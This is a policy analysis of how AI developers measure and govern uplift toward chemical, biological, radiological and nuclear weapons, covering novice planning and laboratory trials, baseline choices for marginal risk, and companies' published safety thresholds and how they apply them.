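The largest planning trial came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and asked them to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on behalf of a fictional character with a limited budget. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, and another had only ordinary internet search. A third planned with internet search on the first day and revised the plan with the model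 on the second. Experts who did not know which plans had AI help scored each stage for qualities such as accuracy and the chance of success.

The researchers called the uplift material only if the model raised at least one score by a tenth of the scale or more, and the gain remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met them, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological domain, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

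How well the model taught was a poor predictor of whether it improved the plans. Experts rated its instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases, about the same share as in the radiological cases, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A company that tests only how well its model explains things could therefore overestimate the danger or misjudge where it lies.

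A rule this strict can also miss real help. In the chemical domain, the model improved operational parts of the revised plans, but the overall result still counted as no material uplift. Some of the measured improvement in revised plans may also have come from the extra day of work, because nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model. The rule also requires new plans to improve, which protects the final verdict from this error but not the separate figures for revision.

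Nobody can safely carry out such plans to see whether they work, so every score is an expert's opinion. Most experts overestimated the novices in Active Site's trial.

### What changes the result

Uplift seems to depend heavily on the type of work. The gains were large on computer problems, mixed in attack plans and hard to detect in the laboratory. But the trials also differed in their participants and models, so the pattern does not prove that laboratory work made the gains harder to detect. Researchers could test this by giving the same group a harmless problem to solve first on paper and then at the bench.

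The difficulty of the task determines how many people a trial needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because tasks that most people can already do leave little room for improvement. The core tasks in Active Site's trial were so hard that few people finished them even with AI, and a sample of 153 was too small. Measuring each step of the work separately gives useful results in both situations.

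Researchers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, while a trial without them measures what the model can do, which is the relevant result for an open-weight model or a stolen one. RAND's teams in 2024 used models that sometimes refused to help, so refusals may explain part of that null result. Safeguards do not always make a large difference, however. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards on models from 2025.

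Skill in using the model is harder to control. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of people never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is some evidence against the idea that the novices only needed to use AI more, but we can infer little from it about people who have learned to use AI well. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial warns that a trial may underestimate what people could achieve after more practice, or with tools that others later build around the same model.

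The results also go out of date quickly. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and Active Site published the results about six months after it ended. By the time of the reanalysis, most of the models were well over a year old.

### Who remains untested

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial with models newer than those of summer 2025. We can therefore still only predict that the better advice of 2026 models would help more novices succeed. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had failed because of a wrong plan.

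The lack of experiments on trained biologists doing laboratory work is an even larger gap. Anthropic has tested them only on planning, and the laboratory trials recruited only beginners. A biologist with some years of experience can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer, but also needs less help. It is therefore hard to guess whether the uplift would be larger or smaller than for a novice, though even a smaller uplift could add more risk.

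METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for original work than for an established procedure. Active Site thinks it could extend its method to doctoral students, chemical synthesis and biological design tools.

No published trial has covered every step of making a weapon. Active Site's participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an attacker would have to acquire both without attracting attention. The participants also worked alone, so the trial could not measure how much AI would help a small team whose members have different skills.

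Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would have been cheap. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using the results to check whether faster written tests are still a good guide. This schedule suits only models whose safeguards the company can still tighten after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that after release, so it would need the result beforehand.

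## Choosing what to compare a model with

The result of an uplift trial depends on what the group without the new model is allowed to use. Active Site allowed that group to use the internet but not AI. A company about to release a model could argue that the group should also have the AI models already on the market, since a real attacker would have them.

The novice in the earlier example has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project without AI and a 3% chance with a new model. The table adds invented figures for the same novice using other tools.

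| Baseline | Novice's chance at the baseline | Chance with the new model, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| The best AI of a fixed past year, such as 2023 | 1.1% | 2.7 |
| The best open-weight model available today | 2.4% | 1.25 |
| The developer's previous model | 2.7% | 1.1 |
| A competitor's current model | 3.0% | 1.0 |

If the developer's threshold is a doubling of the novice's chance, the model crosses it in the first two rows but not in the other three. A developer could therefore run every test honestly and still determine the result by choosing which row to use. Advice to developers often leaves this choice to them. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases".

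A comparison with the developer's previous model helps to decide whether a new release needs a full review. A comparison with a competitor's model estimates what an attacker could get elsewhere, but it should count only the help an attacker can get despite that model's safeguards, which the competitor may tighten at any time. An open-weight model is a more stable baseline because nobody can withdraw it. GovAI also lists human performance as a baseline, as when researchers compare a model's score on a virology test with virologists' scores. This measures the model's ability, but not how much it would help anyone.

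### Small steps that each pass

Suppose developers release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each release adds exactly 10%. After n releases, the risk is 1.1ⁿ times its original level. Eight releases would therefore raise it to 2.14 times that level, even though each one passed the test.

Eight releases need not take long, because everyone's models count, and four came out during Active Site's trial alone.

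In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used. They warn that a shift to post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

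Small increases from one model to the next are also nearly impossible to measure. A repeat of Active Site's trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to detect a doubling, and a similar calculation gives about 25,000 for a 10% increase. A company that compares each model with the last one will therefore almost always find no significant difference, even if the risk is rising steadily. A fixed baseline lets the increases build up until a trial of practical size can detect them.

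The Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with fixed baselines. Such baselines could handicap a careful developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and they don't account for changes unrelated to AI. A fairly simple solution to the second problem is to hold the AI constant and keep everything else up to date. The comparison would then be with a novice who has today's laboratory equipment and prices but only the AI of 2023.

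Some companies already compare their models with the tools of a fixed year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for models that give novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. For novices in biology, the choice between those two years probably matters little, because the early trials found no significant benefit from the models of 2023.

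A baseline can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The lowest tier in OpenAI's framework covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no year specified for that comparison. In 2021 a search engine gave a list of links. Search engines now provide AI-written answers too, so the same definition compares models with a much more helpful tool.

### What the companies' policies allow

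By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models. GovAI found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, at least implicitly, to comparing their models with competitors' models. The references vary a lot. Microsoft's framework explicitly mentions open-weight models, whereas Amazon's mentions only "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

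Meta built the comparison into its thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

This test has a strange consequence when two models are equally capable. Suppose two companies release such models on the same day, and a terrorist could use either to carry out an attack. Removing either model would not prevent the attack, because the terrorist would use the other. Neither model is therefore uniquely enabling, although there would have been no attack if neither company had released its model.

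Courts have faced this problem before. GovAI gives the example of a worker who develops cancer after a career in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure in their mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

OpenAI treats comparison with other developers' systems as an exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information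 to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow this, but its conditions make such a release harder than the report suggests. For instance, if the rival later strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own to keep them stronger than the rival's.

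The baseline risk from other companies' models is one of the factors OpenAI's safety advisers consider when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This less noticed part of the framework may matter more than the exception. It is a routine part of the assessment and isn't subject to the exception's conditions, so a competitor's model could influence the verdict without any public announcement.

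The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company strengthened its safeguards in response to Astra's critical rating. A revision of the framework is coming. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said its approach had to extend beyond the current framework.

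Anthropic has changed its policy more. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it said more broadly that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The version in force since July 2026 no longer has that clause.

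Anthropic still uses the comparison. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did, except where the clause applied. Now it says it will keep or improve its existing protections against its models helping with known biological and chemical weapons, regardless of competitors. It also recommends standards for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet them alone.

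The new policy makes the comparison more visible. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide AI risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

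Anthropic also uses competitors to raise its own standard. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay its own models until it can do the same. A model counts as highly capable if it can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If even one of these competitors can't make a strong case, the promise no longer binds Anthropic, although it may still choose to wait.

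### The open-weight models of August 2025

OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models involved such a comparison. Because the models were open-weight, OpenAI had to assess what a determined attacker could turn them into.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "high" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

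The comparison with o3 is reassuring only because o3 was rated below "high". An attacker had to get past the safeguards on o3 but could remove them from gpt-oss, so a weaker open-weight model might still have been more useful for misuse than a stronger hosted one. That rating also did not make o3 harmless, given how well it had done on the virology troubleshooting test.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models was the right way to estimate what its release would add, because attackers could download those models too. But a slight increase in biological capability is the kind of step that passes every time in the 10% example, and once gpt-oss was released, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. OpenAI had a stronger basis for the release than this comparison alone, because it had also checked the retrained model against a threshold that did not depend on what competitors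 had done.

### When a safeguard does little good

The argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that attackers will use an equally capable model without safeguards if one is available. The developer would then spend time and money on safeguards that block some requests from students, doctors and security researchers but don't stop the attackers.

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for the industry, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep releasing models, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence that a pause would have had this effect.

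How much a safeguard achieves depends on how many attackers would switch. Let B be the number of people a year whom one company's safeguards prevent from getting dangerous help, and s the share of them who would get equivalent help from another model anyway. If the company removed its safeguards, the number of people who got help only because of that decision would be:

B × (1 − s)

Suppose B is 200 and the safeguards also refuse 20,000 legitimate requests a year. If 95% of the attackers would switch successfully, removing the safeguards helps only 10 more of them, and the company has been refusing 2,000 legitimate requests for each attacker it really stopped. If only half would switch successfully, removing the safeguards helps 100 more attackers, and the company has been refusing 200 legitimate requests for each one it really stopped. The case for lowering safeguards therefore depends on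 s, which nobody has measured.

GovAI gives several reasons to expect that fewer attackers would switch to a more permissive model than companies might assume. An attacker may not know that another model is more permissive, particularly if nobody has published its dangerous capabilities. Switching may also be difficult, since running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some technical skill. Many attackers will try the model they already use, so a popular company that lowers its safeguards to match an obscure competitor's could add a lot of risk.

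Even attackers who switch models may gain from using both. GovAI cites research suggesting that people can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. For example, one model might plan well and rarely refuse requests, while the other is better at troubleshooting.

The company first has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It would know far less about a competitor's model. Published test results may exaggerate what a model can do, and a company may keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Competitors could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did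 in 2025, but a company under commercial pressure still has a motive to see its rival's safeguards as weak.

If several companies follow the same rule, one developer that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the careless developer stops 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI stops 95%. OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective. It would then have to rely on its other condition, that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, which again requires estimating s.

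The argument is most convincing for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model equivalent to one that is free to download. GovAI notes that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker protection of a model's weights if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to let companies make this comparison with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their weights. It is less clear whether companies may use the comparison to weaken safeguards against misuse.

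### Railways and laboratories

Comparing new systems with existing ones is older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, the French initials for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The railway rule works in nearly the opposite way to the AI companies' clauses, though they sound similar. A railway has to match the current standard of safety, so each improvement makes the test harder for the next system. An AI company that lowers its safeguards because of a careless competitor is comparing itself with one of the worst examples. GovAI remarks that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its precautions because another airline had killed more people.

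A new AI model usually adds to the models already in use, whereas a new railway signalling system replaces the old one. Railway passengers then face the new system's risk instead of the old one's, but AI models accumulate, and open-weight ones stay in circulation indefinitely. Ten models that are each no more dangerous than the first can therefore be more dangerous together than the first alone.

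Biosafety is a closer parallel. If many laboratories already hold a virus, reviewers may reasonably think that one more adds little danger, whereas a new pathogen would bring a new one. This reasoning works for theft, because a thief who can't get into one laboratory can try another, but it works badly for accidents, because every laboratory adds its own chance of a leak. Laboratories also operate under strict regulation, as GovAI points out, so the comparison does not replace a minimum standard for them, whereas it could for AI.

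The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* imagines a laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Suppose there are 99 others just as careless. The chance of at least one pandemic that month is 63.0% without this laboratory and 63.4% with it, so its director could claim to add only 0.4 percentage points. But the laboratory still raises the expected number of pandemics by 0.01, exactly as it would if the others did not exist. Its contribution looks small only because the chance of at least one pandemic doesn't account for a second one in the same month.

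The same arithmetic applies to accidents with AI systems. For misuse, a competitor's model does reduce the harm that another model adds, but only to the extent that the same attackers would have used the competitor's model to do the same harm. A company that relies on this comparison should therefore give evidence about attackers' alternatives as well as its rivals' behaviour.

### Reporting two figures

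A single baseline can't show both what one release adds and how far the total has risen, so a developer should report two figures:

A = E[H | release] − E[H | AI of a fixed past year]

M = E[H | release] − E[H | today's alternatives]

A is the harm that AI has added since the fixed year, including the new model's share, and M is the harm that this release adds beyond what the models already available contribute. If the expected harm in the 10% example was 100 deaths a year at the start, then at the eighth release A is about 114 deaths a year and M is about 19.

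M is the figure to use when deciding what to do about this particular model, because it estimates how many deaths the company could prevent by withholding it. Estimating M again with stronger safeguards in place would show how many deaths those safeguards could prevent. If M is close to zero, strict safeguards may harm legitimate users more than they protect anyone.

A is the figure to use when deciding whether the total is tolerable. If A gets too high, no single company may be able to bring it down, but governments could set a common minimum for safeguards, and health agencies could prepare for more attacks. A is also harder to manipulate. A company can reduce M by waiting until a competitor has released a similar model, but the order in which the two companies release their models hardly affects A.

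Anthropic's policy comes fairly close to this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. But it must publish the detailed comparison with competitors only if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on the comparison. It would not have to publish one for a model that adds a little risk while the total still seems acceptable, which is when small increases are easiest to overlook.

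Researchers could estimate the uplift behind both figures in one trial with three groups. The first group would have the new model, the second would have the best alternatives an attacker can get today, and the third would have only the internet without AI, as a stand-in for the fixed year. The difference between the first two groups would often be too small to measure. In that case, the developer should report the range of values the trial could not rule out, instead of reporting no difference.

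The alternatives a model is compared with should also depend on how it is released. For a hosted model, they include anything an attacker can use now, and the company can revise its estimate of marginal uplift when a competitor tightens its safeguards or withdraws a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond in that way, so it should count only other open-weight models, because a competitor's hosted model may be gone in a year while downloaded copies of its own model will still be in use.

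Reporting A is of little use unless someone has set a limit on it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company that chooses its limit only after reaching it will be tempted to move the baseline forward a few years, which would make A small again without reducing the risk.

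## How AI companies set and trigger their thresholds

AI companies have written definitions of their limits on dangerous capabilities, much as the NSABB did with its four attributes. A company must also decide how sure to be that a model has crossed a limit before acting. Companies publish less about this decision than about the definitions, although the decision often determines which safeguards a model gets.

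### The biological thresholds side by side

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also has two, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a single level, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | What the company then does |
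|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Puts safeguards in place before release and protects the model against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Needs safeguards during development as well |
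| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Filters requests and answers, exempts trusted users, pays outsiders to find weaknesses and tightens security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
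| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | Makes a written case before general release that the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's level are similar, but a model that reaches one would not always reach the others. OpenAI and Anthropic define the attacker mainly by training, while Google DeepMind does so by resources. A retired virologist with $5,000 to spend fits Google DeepMind's description but not the other two, because a virologist is not a novice.

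Google DeepMind's threshold also refers to expected harm, so a model that helps each attacker only slightly could cross it if there were enough attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic consider only how much the model helps, so they don't have to estimate the number of attackers, but they don't quantify how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant".

CB-2 adds less to the CB-1 safeguards than one might expect. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They say that a developer whose model reaches CB-2 should show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to bypass its safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet those recommendations on its own, so a CB-2 rating would commit the company to much less than it thinks the danger requires.

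### The revision of May 2026

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. The old wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect that April.

| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist |
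| Task | Create or obtain a novel weapon and deploy it | Everything from designing the agent to deploying it |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The change in the degree of help makes the threshold harder to cross. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success alone, 6% with a model and 20% with a leading specialist. A sixfold increase is significant help on almost any reading, so the model would meet that part of the April wording. But it adds only 5 of the 19 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it falls far short of replacing the specialist. The change in the possible damage makes the threshold easier to cross, because weapons no worse than COVID-19 now count.

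Anthropic's stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The company regards scarce expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons, so it asks whether a model removes that barrier.

On its updates page, Anthropic says the new version "revises" the threshold, but in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests, it calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes a passage in which Anthropic adds that its earlier arguments for rating models below CB-2 would still work under the new definition. That is probably true where the definition became stricter, but a model that can't help make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 could still help make one as bad as COVID-19.

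A later Anthropic model shows how much the wording matters. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model below CB-2 but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the April wording. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, because significant help with some weapons might not extend to one far worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic would have had to argue that, whereas under the new wording it could concede the significant help and still rate the model below CB-2.

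In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For instance, a model might save a state programme years of work even if the programme already employs a leading specialist. Anthropic addressed such programmes in March 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs".

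The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because the new wording took effect on 26 May, two days before the date given for the Opus 4.8 system card by MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's biological evidence. But staff may only notice unclear wording when they have to apply it to a real model. Mowshowitz argues that companies should be much more reluctant to change their rules when a decision is pending. A company that does change a threshold just before a release could rate the model under both wordings and publish both results.

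### One result and two decisions

Even with a perfectly worded threshold, a company must decide what to do when the evidence is unclear about whether a model has crossed it. The company can add safeguards only when tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can add them unless tests rule that out.

Two companies with the same threshold could respond differently to Active Site's pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold gain with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose both set their threshold at a doubling. A company that waits for proof of a doubling would add no safeguards, because the lower end of the range is below 2. A company that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would add them, because the upper end is above 2.

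The table gives the chance that each company would add safeguards after a trial whose estimate was as uncertain as Active Site's.

| True effect of the model on the chance of success | Company that waits for proof | Company that acts unless it can rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% | 42% |
| Doubles it | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Triples it | 24% | 99.9% |

If a model tripled novices' success, the company that waits for proof would fail to add stronger safeguards about three times in four. The other company would almost never make that mistake, but 42% of the time it would restrict a model that didn't help novices at all.

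A trial with about four times as many people would halve the uncertainty. The chance of restricting the useless model would then fall from 42% to 1%, and the company that waits for proof would have a 71% chance of catching the model that triples success, up from 24%.

The choice of rule also affects how well companies test. If a company must add safeguards only when there is proof of danger, a small, inconclusive trial lets it release the model without them. If it must add safeguards unless it can rule out the danger, an inconclusive trial leaves it having to add them, so it has a reason to pay for a better trial.

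The "non-trivial likelihood" standard in the 2024 US policy on dual-use research falls between the two rules. It is harder to check than a confidence interval, but it lets reviewers act on a moderate probability.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic adopted the precautionary rule in October 2024. It had relied on tests specified in advance, but now required an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Under the March 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model if it had made that argument. If the model had passed the threshold, the company needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before releasing it.

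In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for them, though it had not concluded that the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the tests that preceded this decision. They included trials in which people planned to acquire a weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, virology tasks, and tests of whether the models could get past the screening of DNA orders.

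OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to make a strong case that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that a company that waited for their results would nearly always be deciding about an outdated model.

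The decision on Opus 4 was cautious, but the protections had limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, shortly before the release, and narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, whereas the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared way round the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. This is a sensible argument about novices, but Anthropic had again changed a standard just before having to meet it.

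Anthropic also failed to carry out its cautious decision fully. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. The added risk was probably modest because the contractors were a small and unusual group of users.

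### What each mistake costs

A company can make two mistakes. It can leave a dangerous model without enough protection, or it can restrict a harmless one. Let L be the cost of leaving the dangerous model unprotected, C the cost of restricting the harmless one, and q the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting the model is the better choice if:

q × L > (1 − q) × C

This is the same as q > C ÷ (C + L). If L is 99 times C, the company should act when it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. If C and L are equal, it should act only above 50%. The usual 95% confidence interval ignores both C and L, so a company that relies on it is implicitly choosing how to weigh the two mistakes.

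For a hosted model, L is limited to the harm done before the company notices its mistake and adds protection. An open-weight model has no such limit, so its developer should need less evidence before withholding it.

Much of C falls on legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, to reduce false alarms. Some of the newly allowed requests may be harmful, but the company evidently thought it had been refusing a great deal of ordinary biology.

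The new filter still bars dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so scientists who study dangerous agents to defend against them are among those it hampers most. A vetting programme can reduce this burden. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The cheaper and quicker such vetting becomes, the easier it is to justify acting on weak evidence. People without an institution behind them may still struggle to qualify.

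Acting on doubt also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it get other companies and governments to act, but it found that "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for doing so. A company can justify safeguards for its own model on that basis, but a government that wants to impose them on every developer will probably need a stronger case.

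### Where the latest models stand

Anthropic has become more definite about whether its models have CB-1 capabilities. It first said it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having them, a precautionary wording. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That judgement still rests on indirect evidence, because there has been no laboratory trial of so recent a model.

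The company has become less certain about CB-2. It rated Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it rated Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". According to Webull, the company rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low in its August 2026 risk report, but stressed substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. A model can have a dangerous capability and still pose a low risk, because the risk rating takes safeguards into account and the capability thresholds do not.

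The November release, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research problems, which concerned rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria.

- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
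- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.
- No report on this model or an earlier one has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often cited papers of only superficial relevance and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

The time savings suggest that the model meets the threshold, while the feasibility scores and its poor judgement suggest that it doesn't. It makes sense to give the scores and judgement more weight, because a leading specialist is valuable largely for knowing which ideas are worth pursuing. The time savings are estimates and opinions, not measurements against a group working without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

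MCNAIR found that Anthropic's CB-2 assessment relied heavily on such human-run evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 dated from May, several months before the model's release.

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed the threshold because the company was unsure whether it had. Anthropic has not applied that rule to its CB-2 ratings. In 2026, it acknowledged doubt about CB-2 but still rated its models below it. That doubt did lead the company to give Fable 5 protections against help with novel weapons. This combination of rating and safeguards may have been right, but no published rule required it.

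### Intermediate warning levels

The existing thresholds describe a complete weapons project, which no company can ethically test. To show that a model has crossed one, a company needs evidence about every stage of the project, but to show that it hasn't, the company needs only one stage where the model fails. Even an honest reviewer will then tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Some commentators have therefore proposed warning levels below the existing thresholds.

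A warning level would instead apply to one bottleneck and be based on something the company can measure, such as the time a task takes or how often a person has to correct the model. The company would announce the level and the response in advance. Suppose Anthropic had promised to extend its safeguards if graders estimated that a model saved experts more than 10 working days on the research exercise. Mythos 5.2 would have crossed that level, and Opus 5.5 would not. Anthropic would then have extended its safeguards automatically, whatever it decided about CB-2, unless it published a reason for an exception.

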